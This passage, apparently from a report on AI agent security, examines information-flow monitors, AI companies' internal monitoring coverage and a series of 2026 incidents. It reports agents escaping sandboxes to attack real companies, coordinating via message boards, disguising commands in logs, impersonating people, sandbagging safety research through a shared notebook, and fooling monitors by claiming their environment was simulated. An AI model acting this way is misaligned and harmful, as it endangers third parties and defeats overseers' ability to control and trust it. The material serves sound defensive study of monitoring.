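A monitor must identify where data came from to decide whether it may leave. Kairos can't follow a value through the model, so it compares text at the boundary, ignoring capitalization and spaces. The comparison fails if the agent rewords something from a trusted source, and Kairos then defers the effect, which only causes a delay. Rewording confidential text is more serious, because the comparison may fail and the monitor could then release the text. The researchers therefore assume that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise what it has read.

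Tether, the monitor for command-line agents that Sistla and colleagues built, attaches a label to every file instead. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing network requests at a local proxy. It uses these records to infer a sequence of simple actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks the actions against a policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and sends the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

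In its simplest form, the policy has one rule: an agent may upload a file only if its label is Public. The table applies this rule to the earlier example of the status report and the confidential inventory.

| Command | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allowed | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allowed | Sensitive |
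| Upload the report | Sensitive | Denied | Sensitive |

The method is called information-flow control. Tether's full set of confidentiality labels runs from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. When data from several sources comes together, the result takes the highest label among them, which the paper writes as a "join", with the sign ⊔. If σ(f) is the label of file f, and T is the label of everything the agent itself has read so far, then the main rules are:

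- when the agent reads f, T becomes T ⊔ σ(f);
- when the agent writes to f, σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T;
- when a command copies f to g, σ(g) takes the label σ(f), joined with a label for g's folder, and T stays the same.

Each copy keeps the label of the file it came from, so a single rule denies the upload even if the inventory goes through ten temporary files first. The rule still allows the upload of a different report copied from a public template. Sistla and colleagues wrote an OpenShell policy for the same example and found that it would allow all three commands, because it checks the paths and the destination but doesn't track where the report's content came from.

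A similar pair of labels, Trusted and Untrusted, records whether outsiders could have written the data. The policy can use these labels to stop an agent from copying text from a stranger's web page into an important settings file.

Tether can't tell whether a program has mixed data, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as if it may contain data from the first, even if the script wrote something unrelated. Schneider's analysis suggests that some caution like this is unavoidable. Whether information flows from one place to another depends partly on what the program would have done with different data, but a monitor observes only the actual run. It can therefore prevent leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule that also forbids some harmless runs.

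### What the proofs and tests of Tether cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean, which Agenra also uses. They proved that adding a permissive rule can't cancel a denial, that no rule can bypass a policy marked as required, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that a denied action leaves all labels unchanged.

They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. One is that if a run starts without Secret data in the agent's context, none ever enters the context. Another is that Secret data never leaves the local machine and Sensitive data reaches only the local machine or the application's own services. A third is that the agent can't obtain administrator rights once it has read anything Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted. The proofs cover any number of steps, so spreading a leak over many of them doesn't help an attacker.

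But the proofs are about the simple actions, and the agent's commands reach the computer as low-level system calls. If Tether misses a copy when it translates the calls, the label is wrong and the proof gives no protection. The researchers could test this translation but not prove it correct. They generated random chains of file operations, carried each one out with randomly chosen commands, and checked that Tether made the same decision as a reference version. They also had a model try to get past the monitor in ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions of the monitor as they repaired the gaps it had found. The first version had the same proved core, so the 40 per cent success rate shows how much depends on the software around a proof.

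The main test of Tether replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. The test also ran Auto Mode, the model-based monitor of the coding agent Claude Code, on the same recordings, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy in its instructions.

| Monitor | Administration: harmful runs blocked | Administration: harmless runs blocked | Software: harmful runs blocked | Software: harmless runs blocked |
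|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 |
| Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 |

Tether did clearly better on the administration tasks. On the software tasks, Auto Mode with the policy missed two harmful runs but blocked only a third as many harmless ones as Tether did, and some companies would prefer that. Neither version of Auto Mode detected attacks hidden inside scripts, the kind of attack that a monitor of effects is supposed to catch.

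The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. According to Sistla and colleagues, checking 28.2 per cent of the runs in the administration benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the software benchmark requires someone to understand the content. For example, an agent that deliberately puts a fault into a program it is supposed to edit breaks no rule about where data may go. In another 36.3 and 71.5 per cent of runs, respectively, the agent used background processes or databases. Tether can detect and block these, but it can't yet follow data through them. Its perfect recall therefore applies only to the work it can model, which may be a small part of the work at a company whose claims sit in a database.

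The true false alarm rate may also be higher than the measured 4.7 per cent (74 of 1,590 harmless runs), because the researchers refined the policy by checking it on benchmark runs and correcting rules that blocked too much. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 were unrequested edits to protected files, which a cautious insurer might want to know about. Another 17 came from commands such as a search of the whole disk, which opens secret files along with everything else. Harmful runs are also rare in practice. If one run in a thousand is harmful, Tether would block that run and about 47 harmless ones.

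### When everything becomes sensitive

Labels that can only rise become too restrictive over time. Suppose a claims agent reads one medical report in the morning. Its label rises, so every file it writes afterwards takes the higher label, and so does every other agent that reads those files. By the afternoon, none of these agents may email a claimant even harmless information such as the office's opening hours.

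Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied this "label creep" in a simulator. They varied the number of agents, the connections between them and the distribution of tools, and measured how much useful work the rules prevented. The loss of useful work was strongly associated with features of the system's structure (the rank correlation was as high as 0.96, where 1 means that the two always rise together). A deployer can therefore reduce label creep by design, perhaps by giving medical reports to one agent that does nothing else. But Gregory and colleagues found that good design couldn't prevent the loss completely. At some point a person or a program has to deliberately lower a label (declassify).

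Tether slows the process because the agent's own label rises when it reads a file but not when it runs a command that copies one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a label for one part of a model's context is hard to define, because the model processes it all as one stream of text. The paper suggests following the boundaries between messages, or using graded labels that estimate how much of an output came from each source. It also suggests that a digital signature could justify a less restrictive label, for example on documentation from a known supplier.

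Kairos declassifies through its oracle, one effect at a time. If the oracle lets the agent write to an address it found in a letter, the address is still untrusted afterwards, so the next message to it has to wait for the oracle again. This is safer than approving the address permanently, but it adds to the delays that made Kairos less useful on open-ended tasks.

### What the user meant

Even perfect labels wouldn't settle every case. The earlier test for leaks compared an agent with a reference agent that never obeys untrusted text. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends this comparison to actions. An agent passes if an attacker can make it take only actions that some untrusted content could also lead the reference agent to take.

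Dongol's example is the task "pay the invoice in Bob's latest email". An agent fails the test if it obeys an instruction in the invoice to make a second payment, because no invoice would make the reference agent pay twice. But it passes if it obeys an instruction to change the payee. The reference agent would have paid the same person if the invoice had named them as payee, so the instruction gave the attacker no new power.

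The verdict is consistent, but the insurer would still lose money because the task itself lets the sender of an email choose who gets paid. The insurer could fix this by taking account numbers only from its own database of approved payees. In Kairos's terms, it would declare the database a trusted source and leave the inbox untrusted, so that the policy could check the payee. Someone at the insurer has to think of this fix, because neither a sandbox nor a proof will provide it.

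### How safe are the assumptions?

The guarantees of confinement are only as good as the three conditions attached to them.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox does not fully protect if part of an agent can communicate through an unfiltered channel or use a helper program outside the sandbox. Schneider made a similar point about the rule against sending messages, which works only if its author has identified every way to send one, and some of those may be deep in the system. Tether, for instance, has to block a few operating system features outright because they move data without the usual read and write calls.

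Kairos also excludes covert channels, such as a pattern in the timing of permitted requests, and harm caused by the text of the agent's reply. For example, if the agent tells a handler that a claimant has changed banks and the handler pays the wrong account, this does not violate the monitor's guarantees.

The boundary also ends at the insurer's own machine. When an agent calls a tool on another company's server, the monitor can check the request but can't observe what the server does with it. Adam and colleagues propose that tool developers wrap each risky operation in a small sandbox that enforces the customer's rules, and that an automatic code analysis check whether they have done so. The customer would also need technical proof that the server is running the analysed code. This requires many developers to cooperate, so for now the insurer might do better to keep sensitive data away from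 remote tools.

**A sound host.** For Kairos, the trusted computing base consists of the microVM software, the monitor and the host machine. Tether's includes the operating system kernel, the tracing software, the proxy, the code that infers actions, and Lean itself. By Anderson's standard, even a few hundred thousand instructions were too many to analyse. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, although any one machine uses only a fraction of them. *Kairos* assumes, but doesn't demonstrate, that its trusted components are small enough to validate. The microVM gives the agent less of the host's software to attack, because the agent doesn't share the host's kernel. But both papers exclude escapes from the sandbox, and in 2026 several agents reached systems outside their test environments, mostly because those environments were misconfigured.

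Unless the model runs inside the closed environment, the agent has to connect to the model provider, and it sends the provider nearly everything it reads as part of the next model call. Kairos decrypts and logs this traffic but always lets it through, trusting the provider as though it were inside the boundary. Labeling a file Secret therefore doesn't keep it from the provider. If the provider also runs tools on its own servers, such as web search, their effects don't cross the insurer's boundary.

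The insurer can remove this assumption by running an open-weight model inside the environment, if one is good enough for the work. Otherwise, it can route the link through its own gateway, allow only its own account, and turn off any provider tools it doesn't need.

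## How much of their own AI use do AI companies monitor?

An AI company is better placed than the insurer to check every call. It runs its models on machines it controls, so every call from its own staff and agents must reach one of its servers. These calls also matter more than the insurer's, because the agents help build the next models. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic says it uses Claude in research, model training and security, sometimes with no human operator. By August, according to The Next Web, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products.

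OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much of this internal use they monitor, and neither monitors all of it.

### OpenAI's 99.9 per cent

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9 per cent of its internal coding-agent traffic for signs of misalignment, roughly behaviour its staff would object to if they fully understood it. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most powerful models. It read everything the agent had read and done, including its tool calls and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes.

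The remaining traffic, less than 0.1 per cent, came mostly from custom or local setups. It probably isn't typical, since people tend to build their own setup when they are doing something unusual.

The 99.9 per cent is a share of coding traffic only. It excludes staff's other uses of the models, customers' calls, and the runs in which the company trains and tests new models. Suppose an AI company makes a million internal calls a day, of which 600,000 come from coding agents, 300,000 from training and testing, and 100,000 from everything else. If it monitors 99.9 per cent of the coding calls and nothing else, it monitors about 60 per cent of all internal calls. OpenAI may well monitor its other traffic too. But test runs turned out to matter that summer, when OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a sealed test environment.

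The figure also counts only traffic to and from the model, so it leaves out much of what a script does once it starts. Any check on tool calls has the same limitation.

OpenAI said that its monitor had caught agents working around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet, but no real case of sabotage or scheming (secretly working towards goals of their own). As evidence of recall, it said that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently, as well as others. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because employees report only what they happen to notice. Another worry is that if a company's best model monitors copies of itself and is scheming, it might not flag the others. OpenAI partly addresses this by checking each run several times with different models, some of them older.

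All of this is offline monitoring. Thirty minutes is quick for a human review, but an agent can delete a lot of files in that time.

### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, which covers events up to 15 July, gives a more detailed breakdown. Two models read samples of Anthropic's internal traffic after the fact. Claude Opus 4.6 reads only completions, the text that the agent's model wrote. Claude Opus 4.8 also reads the prompt, which for an agent usually includes much of the session so far. The table follows the passage that thezvi quotes.

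| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share the monitor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from the most common agent harnesses | Opus 4.6 | All |
| Other completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | 5% |
| Calls that might take a consequential action, from the most common coding harnesses | Opus 4.8 | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | 0.2% |
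| All traffic | Opus 4.8 | A further 0.02%, not consistently |
| Anything that Opus 4.6 flags | Opus 4.8 | All |

The rates apply to most, but not all, internal users. Anthropic also excludes some non-coding use from offline monitoring, though it logs most of that use and could review the logs later.

The monitors look for deception, sabotage of the assigned task, actions that weaken the company's security, and attempts to make an agent harder to observe. thezvi would also have them flag any behaviour they can't explain, even when no rule covers it.

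Roughly half of the text from agent harnesses reaches Opus 4.8 at some point, according to ai.rud.is. This is more than the 25 per cent sampling rate would suggest, probably because a prompt late in a session repeats what came before, so one sampled call can cover a lot of earlier work.

The rates differ so much because Anthropic concentrates on the traffic where it expects an agent could do harm. That is a sensible use of a limited budget if the expectation is right. According to ai.rud.is, the evaluation incidents that made Anthropic raise its estimate of misalignment risk occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent. thezvi argues that monitoring should never treat any kind of traffic as completely safe, and suggests giving every output a small random chance of review. The extra 0.02 per cent comes close to this, but Anthropic says it doesn't apply it consistently.

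Anthropic says its monitoring misses some agent use and has other weaknesses. It describes them only in the unredacted version of its report, to keep them out of search engines and training data. It also asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, and none named the ones Anthropic had in mind.

A staff member of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic says none was as severe as those it already knew about. Prompted by a Claude Opus model's comment during editing, thezvi finds this less reassuring than it sounds, because it means Anthropic already knew of more serious weaknesses than any the test found. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, may refer to the same exercise. Three days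 later, Anthropic corrected the update to say that the red-teaming had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

### Fifty cases a week

People review very little of what the monitors read. A second stage filters out common causes of false alarms and summarises what is left. Anthropic's researchers then review about 50 trajectories a week, each the record of one agent's run. At an hour each, that would be a little more than one full-time job.

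The filter has to be strict to get the number that low. In the test results that thezvi discusses, it cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. An agent that misbehaves repeatedly should still get caught if these losses are more or less random, but if they follow a pattern, one kind of misbehaviour could go unseen for a long time.

The people who review flags also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate system that checks the company's training environments, the tasks on which models practise. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

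Companies can also record activity without anyone reading the record. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document, describes a group of Claude agents that shared a notebook while working on a safety research task. One agent was uneasy about the task and wrote in the notebook that it would stop looking for new techniques and only polish existing ones. Other agents read the note and did the same. The automated scores that researchers were watching still looked normal, and it took three days before somebody wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook. The agents hadn't bypassed any log, and the researchers had all the information they needed, but they were relying on the scores to summarize it.

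The chain of thought has also become less dependable. Anthropic tries to keep this reasoning away from the software that scores a model in training, because a model rewarded for nice-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. It found that the reasoning had leaked into scoring in 5.1 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7 per cent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic believes the leak made Mythos Preview harder to monitor. Higher coverage doesn't help, because the monitor already reads the reasoning, which has become less informative.

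### The deleted jobs

The August report includes a case in which an employee's use of AI was neither logged nor covered by offline monitoring, so Anthropic had no record to read. According to ai.rud.is, the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster, a large group of linked computers, that held very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off. Those agents were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, the programs running or waiting to run on the cluster.

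Anthropic discovered the agents because of the missing jobs. No monitor had raised an alarm, and if the agent had done something less noticeable, such as changing one line in a settings file, Anthropic might never have found them.

Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. This is plausible, since agents do make that sort of mistake, but Anthropic acknowledges that it can't confirm it. An investigator would normally read what the agent wrote in the transcript just before it issued the command. Here there was no transcript, so the evidence couldn't show whether the agent had made a mistake or acted maliciously.

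Anderson's warning about exemptions applies here, and this exemption also spread. Somebody may have had a good reason to leave one employee's sessions unlogged, but probably nobody decided to exempt agents that didn't exist yet, on one of the company's most sensitive clusters. A rule attached to a person tends to pass to whatever that person's agents start, while one attached to the cluster would apply to every agent that runs there, whoever started it.

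Anthropic has since added inline controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks, and these would help even where nobody reads the logs. When Anthropic published the report, its offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive clusters.

### Eleven months without a classifier

A much larger failure affected Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where a few contractors had obtained an API key. On these platforms, people who work for outside vendors chat with Anthropic's models and rate the answers. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers that are meant to block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any of the traffic through these platforms, although Anthropic kept the transcripts.

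About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations rather than just choose between fixed answers. The Next Web reports that the vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. It also reports that Anthropic said many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less sophisticated kind of attacker Anthropic worries about.

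The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. The missing record probably explains much of the delay. If the classifiers had kept logging flags without blocking anything, someone reviewing the flags might have asked why flagged conversations from vendors were going ahead. Instead the platforms produced no flags, just as they would have if there had been no misuse.

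The transcripts still existed, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content.

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming by vendors' staff | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 unexplained transcripts and a random 30 of the red-teaming ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take weeks of sustained work.

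I think the transcripts support this conclusion better than the argument about length does.

The 133 million exchanges average about 2,660 for each of the 50,000 people, so many of them came back repeatedly, and a series of short conversations can add up to a long one. thezvi also doubts that harm needs sustained contact. Someone building a weapon may be stuck on only one or two steps, and a single good answer could get them past one. The review covers both possibilities to some extent, because Sonnet 5 read every message, but it would miss any harmful messages that Sonnet 5 failed to recognize.

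The gap already existed when Anthropic wrote its February report, which rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and listed real-time classifiers among the protections. Anthropic now says that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" in February, and it has corrected that rating to "low". (It also raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August, but because of the evaluation incidents.) The February assessment was wrong because it left out a whole route to the models, and testing the classifiers more thoroughly on the other routes would not have revealed the omission. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about, which seems right.

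Two simple measures might have shortened the eleven months. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends that the switch that turns blocking on or off should never also control logging, and that a company should regularly send its filters a test message they should catch. The insurer's tenant restriction needs the same kind of test.

### The changes of 31 August

On 31 August 2026 Anthropic announced changes to its monitoring because its models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It admitted that its earlier work on monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

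The biggest change is a move from offline to inline monitoring for these tests. A new classifier looks for models aggressively probing their test environment, trying to escape from it, or unexpectedly getting internet access. If it finds one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for its riskier training environments, which it had paused for several weeks, and modified that version so that training wouldn't reward models for evading it. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or an updated classifier.

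For everyday internal use, Anthropic extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of agent use with its frontier models. It gave no percentage, so we can't tell how much of the gap in the July figures this closed. It was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than these. The case of the deleted jobs was close to this kind of accident.

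Outside testers of pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to doing their own monitoring. Anthropic asks them to watch the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, and to end the exercise if the model goes beyond its stated scope.

Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. It did find several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, but none of these led to an outside system being compromised.

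In an assessment published in September, Anthropic (2026) describes a later and much larger search. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. A company that keeps its transcripts can therefore review more of its AI use long after the event, at least for a question this specific.

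In the same assessment, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. The new live monitors reliably caught this behaviour. New offline monitors that read the chain of thought would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, which involved Mythos 5, even if they had been run on every transcript.

Anthropic's long-term aim is to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It plans to reach this before its models can automate much of its research. thezvi thinks Anthropic is not close yet. Complete logging with offline review would still fall short of complete mediation, because an agent could act before anyone had checked.

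### Comparing the companies

OpenAI's figure of 99.9 per cent isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's figures of 25 and 0.2 per cent. OpenAI may monitor far more of its coding agents' activity, since its monitor reads whole sessions and Anthropic's fuller monitor only samples them. But Anthropic's lighter monitor reads all extended-thinking completions from the most common harnesses, and Anthropic's lowest rates are for kinds of traffic that OpenAI's figure doesn't include. OpenAI's figure is also from March, while Anthropic's rates are from before the August changes.

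Figures for other developers are harder to find. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its safeguards. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. A developer that had never looked at its feedback platforms would have no classifier gap to report, so ranking a company lower for admitting more would be a mistake.

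Outsiders have so far checked only parts of Anthropic's account. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can demand an external review of the risk reports but had not done so by August. Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review a draft, with access to internal documents, code and Slack channels. After 24 minutes, the model wrote that the section it reviewed was largely candid, but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized the redaction of an entire incident that Anthropic could have described more abstractly. METR has since agreed to investigate the evaluation incidents independently, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it.

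## What went wrong when agents exceeded their limits in 2026?

The incidents that METR agreed to investigate at Anthropic are part of a series that came to light between July and October 2026. Most happened in cybersecurity evaluations, where a company or an official tester measures how well a model can attack computer systems. The testers switch off the usual safeguards to see the model's full abilities, so the test environment has to protect everyone else.

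### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software and retrieve a hidden text called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet connection and no permitted way to contact the others. The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal server that fetched packages from the internet.

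OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had found an unknown flaw in this package server and used it to reach the internet. The models guessed that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers (server programs) that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They also took production credentials and copied four private code repositories. The incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data.

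METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the package server as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied the week of 7 to 13 July, so they didn't examine how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings.

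There were several of those.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | Leaders of the July response didn't grasp that the board existed or why it mattered |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
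| 5 July | The package server had failed, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and made the connection on 20 July |

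The last alert came eight days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face, and 54 days after an agent first got unauthorised internet access through the package server. By then, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. OpenAI's security tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but the people who received it didn't treat it as a reason to stop.

The monitors that read agents' reasoning would have been a better source of warnings, but they didn't run on these evaluations. OpenAI's figure of 99.9 per cent, from March, covered only coding agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because many of the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tuned the monitors in its review with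 hindsight, so its results may be a better guide to a repeat of the July incident than to a new kind of incident.

The agents also tried to make their records misleading. METR found that in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent sometimes disguised which command it was running. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the logs accurately recorded the command that the agent appeared to run. Agents would find it harder to disguise their actions this way if deployers recorded the effects at the system boundary.

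OpenAI shut down the main model involved and removed the package server from the agents' environment. It now runs high-risk code in virtual machines with two independent layers of network control. It also requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a rule would have made pausing the default on 27 June.

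### A connection nobody knew about

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. The exercises were similar to OpenAI's, with a fictional target and a flag to retrieve. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that neither company noticed.

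In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In at least one of those runs, it downloaded user data and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system after its assigned target had shut down on schedule, and stopped when it recognised a real company.

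Anthropic added a fourth case in September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for giving up didn't work. It tried seven more times, and eventually broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

All of this was in the transcripts, but Anthropic was slow to look for it. Anthropic found the first three incidents on 24 July, though the earliest dated from April. The fourth happened in January but was not found until August. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 runs, had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which staff came across while collecting material for METR. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

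Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it began the search. It resumed them with the blocking classifier described earlier and new rules for outside partners.

### Access granted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents open internet access during an evaluation so that they could download tools and work under realistic conditions. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the boundary around its own systems held, and no agent tried to break out of it. But in 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

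In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project, but the volunteer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff ended all the runs within about an hour. The alert depended on the agent choosing a conspicuous route, and AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran. It is now adding one, along with finer network controls, and staff will have to justify internet access for each evaluation.

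### Smaller workarounds

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about actions that Claude had taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but according to Fortune and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

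Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Both developers confirmed this.

### Four causes

Only some of these incidents are failures of complete mediation, which doesn't require the rules behind a check to be good or the agent to behave well.

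| Cause | Clearest case | Failure of complete mediation? |
|---|---|---|
| A wrongly configured boundary | Anthropic's four incidents | Yes: traffic left by a path with no check |
| A software flaw | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes: agents got past the check through a trusted server |
| Deliberate access with poor supervision | AISI | Mostly not: the rules allowed the traffic |
| A model that works around a restriction | Anthropic's October cases | Not by itself |

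Anthropic's four cases are the simplest. Everyone believed the environment blocked internet access, and nobody had tested this by trying a connection that should have failed.

OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent when it tried to connect to the internet directly. But the package server was allowed to make outside connections, so an agent that could make the server send a request for it got around the block. In Anderson's terms, OpenAI had made the server part of its trusted computing base. The server was a large third-party program with unknown flaws, and the agents had plenty of time to look for them.

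A perfect checkpoint on AISI's internet connection would not have prevented the incident, because the rule AISI had chosen allowed the traffic. A stricter list of addresses might not have helped much either, since the agent impersonated people on GitHub, where programmers also get their tools. Somebody or something had to read the messages and judge them. AISI had no live monitor for these actions, but adding one would have achieved little unless AISI had also decided what to forbid.

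If every route around a restriction is also checked, an agent's attempts to get around it fail and leave a record. But an agent that keeps looking finds the routes that aren't checked. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that normal use doesn't reveal unwanted paths, but an agent that won't give up on an impossible task tries things that normal use doesn't. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. AISI likewise found that some of its prompts had wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules.

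### Which monitors would have stopped Anthropic's incidents?

Anthropic ran several monitors over the transcripts of its first three incidents. The new live classifier caught the behaviour reliably, though Anthropic gives no detection rate. Anthropic built the classifier after the incidents to catch this kind of behaviour, so catching it in these transcripts was a minimum requirement and is only weak evidence of how well the classifier would catch future incidents.

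The other monitors weren't built for the purpose, which makes their results more interesting.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers (live), turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto Mode (live), actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged the incident; no rate given |
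| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | Not reported |

The cyber classifiers that normally stop customers from using Claude for attacks would have ended every one of these sessions almost immediately, because the instructions described an attack. Anthropic can't use them in cyber evaluations because they would also block the legitimate exercise.

Auto Mode refuses individual actions but lets the agent continue, so a denial rate of 66 per cent doesn't mean a 66 per cent chance of preventing harm. In a few reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a refusal, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again. Anthropic thinks Auto Mode would have stopped both models. Auto Mode denied only 7 per cent of the research model's actions, perhaps because it had instructions not to block ordinary exercises of this kind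 and the attack looked like one.

The offline monitor combined Claude Opus 4.8 with the second-stage filter from Anthropic's Risk Report. It received all of Mythos 5's actions but failed to flag about 99 per cent of them, so the problem was detection rather than coverage. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was simulated, and the monitor accepted this claim. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed it only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

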